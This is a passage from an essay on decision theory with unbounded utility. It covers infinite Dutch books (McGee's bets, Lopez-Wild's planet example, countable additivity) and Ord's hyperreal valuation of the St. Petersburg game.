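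A ceiling on utility wouldn't help her, since there is only one apple, so the example suggests that the problem with McGee's bets comes from the infinite number of choices. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that someone deciding on all the pieces at once should choose among complete patterns of acceptance and refusal. In McGee's case, taking all the bets is worse than taking none, and taking any finite number is better than taking none. No pattern is best, because Lin can always add another bet. This hardly matters with the stakes in the table, since the bets after the first 20 would together add less than a millionth of a unit to Lin's expected gain, but it matters more if every bet adds a full unit.

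Some patterns have no expected value. If Lin takes only the odd-numbered bets, the sum starts 1.5 − 2.5 + 2.625 − 2.875 + 2.906 and never converges. Arntzenius and colleagues are content not to compare such a pattern with the others.

If the offers come one after another, Lin also needs to control her later choices. She could commit herself to taking exactly 20 bets, but the commitment would have to be very strong. If she had even a one-in-10-million chance of accepting each later bet, independent of the others, she would almost certainly accept infinitely many of them. If she can't bind herself at all, and her present choice doesn't influence later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues think she is rationally required to accept every bet, although she can see that she will lose a unit by doing so. In their view, such an agent suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

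The loss seems less strange if the bets are spread among infinitely many people. Each person takes one bet and expects to gain, while Ivan is certain to profit. Something similar can happen without any bets. Suppose infinitely many friends stand in a line, numbered from zero, and each friend n after the first gives n dollars to the friend before them. Everyone ends up a dollar richer, because friend n receives n + 1 dollars and gives away only n.

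Lopez-Wild thinks that disregarding every infinite Dutch book goes too far. Suppose the angel Gabriel believes that God will pick one of infinitely many planets, each equally likely. He must give each planet a probability that is either zero or smaller than any positive real number. For each planet n, Satan offers a bet that pays Gabriel 1/2ⁿ dollars if God picks a different planet and costs him 2 dollars if God picks planet n. Each bet looks favourable to Gabriel, but if he accepts them all, he is certain to lose 2 dollars on one and win less than 1 dollar in total on the others.

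Gabriel's credences break countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. In 1983, Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish discussed the conflict between breaking this rule and avoiding Dutch books. Arntzenius and colleagues think Gabriel's loss doesn't show that he is irrational. Lopez-Wild points out that the running totals of bets like Satan's never exceed a fixed limit, and that anyone whose credences are countably additive is safe from such books. Gabriel could therefore have avoided his loss by changing his beliefs, but Lin already has the right beliefs about Ivan's coin, so changing them would not be a sensible way to escape McGee's bets.

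This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, but it only removes an objection to Lin's unbounded utility. Being able to commit herself helps her against Ivan but not against the mugger. She has a reason to commit herself before Ivan starts, because she wants to avoid a certain loss of 1 unit. But if she considered the thousand muggings in advance, she would expect to gain 1,000 units from them, so she would rather commit herself to paying.

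### Giving infinite expectations different sizes

A person who keeps unbounded utility could also try to compare infinite expected values instead of treating them all as equal. In the standard theory, a 50% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game has the same infinite value as playing it for certain. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones, to give them different values.

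An infinite sequence of ordinary numbers represents each hyperreal. Ord calls the number represented by 1, 2, 3, 4, … ω. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, … represents 2ω, which is twice as large. To value a gamble with whole-number prizes, he goes through the possible prizes in order of size and keeps a running total of each prize times its probability. In a St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each prize adds 1, so the running totals are

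0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

The nth total is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. The game is therefore worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A probability p of playing the game is worth p times that value.

Ord's method gives tickets A and B the same value because they have the same odds, so Lin has no reason to pay a cent to swap them before she learns anything. But once one of the two friends learns what a ticket is worth, the expected gain from swapping is finite, so the method leaves their decisions unchanged and they still lose 2 cents. It also doesn't change the result for McGee's bets, because each finite group of them has a finite expected value and the complete series is worth −1.

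The values depend on how one adds. Ord notes that adding up the St. Petersburg game toss by toss, rather than prize by prize, gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. His rule also implies, surprisingly, that doubling every prize less than doubles the game's value for someone who values prizes linearly. When the prizes become 4, 8, 16 and so on, each adds 2 to the total, but the first arrives one step later. The doubled game is therefore worth 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2, while the original is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋.

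Some sums have no definite value. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is about ω/2 or −ω/2, depending on a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals that nobody can fully specify. Ord also has no principled reason to measure infinite values with ω rather than some other infinite number, and his values violate the continuity axiom, because any ordinary chance of a prize worth ω is better than the St. Petersburg game. He suggests either giving up the axiom or allowing infinitely small probabilities in it. Russell and Isaacs, among others, rank such gambles without assigning them numbers.

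A common case for bounded utility is that unbounded utility makes some gambles impossible to compare. Ord argues that methods like his undermine this case. To the extent that the methods succeed, Lin has one less reason to adopt a bound on her utility, which would also have protected her from the mugger.
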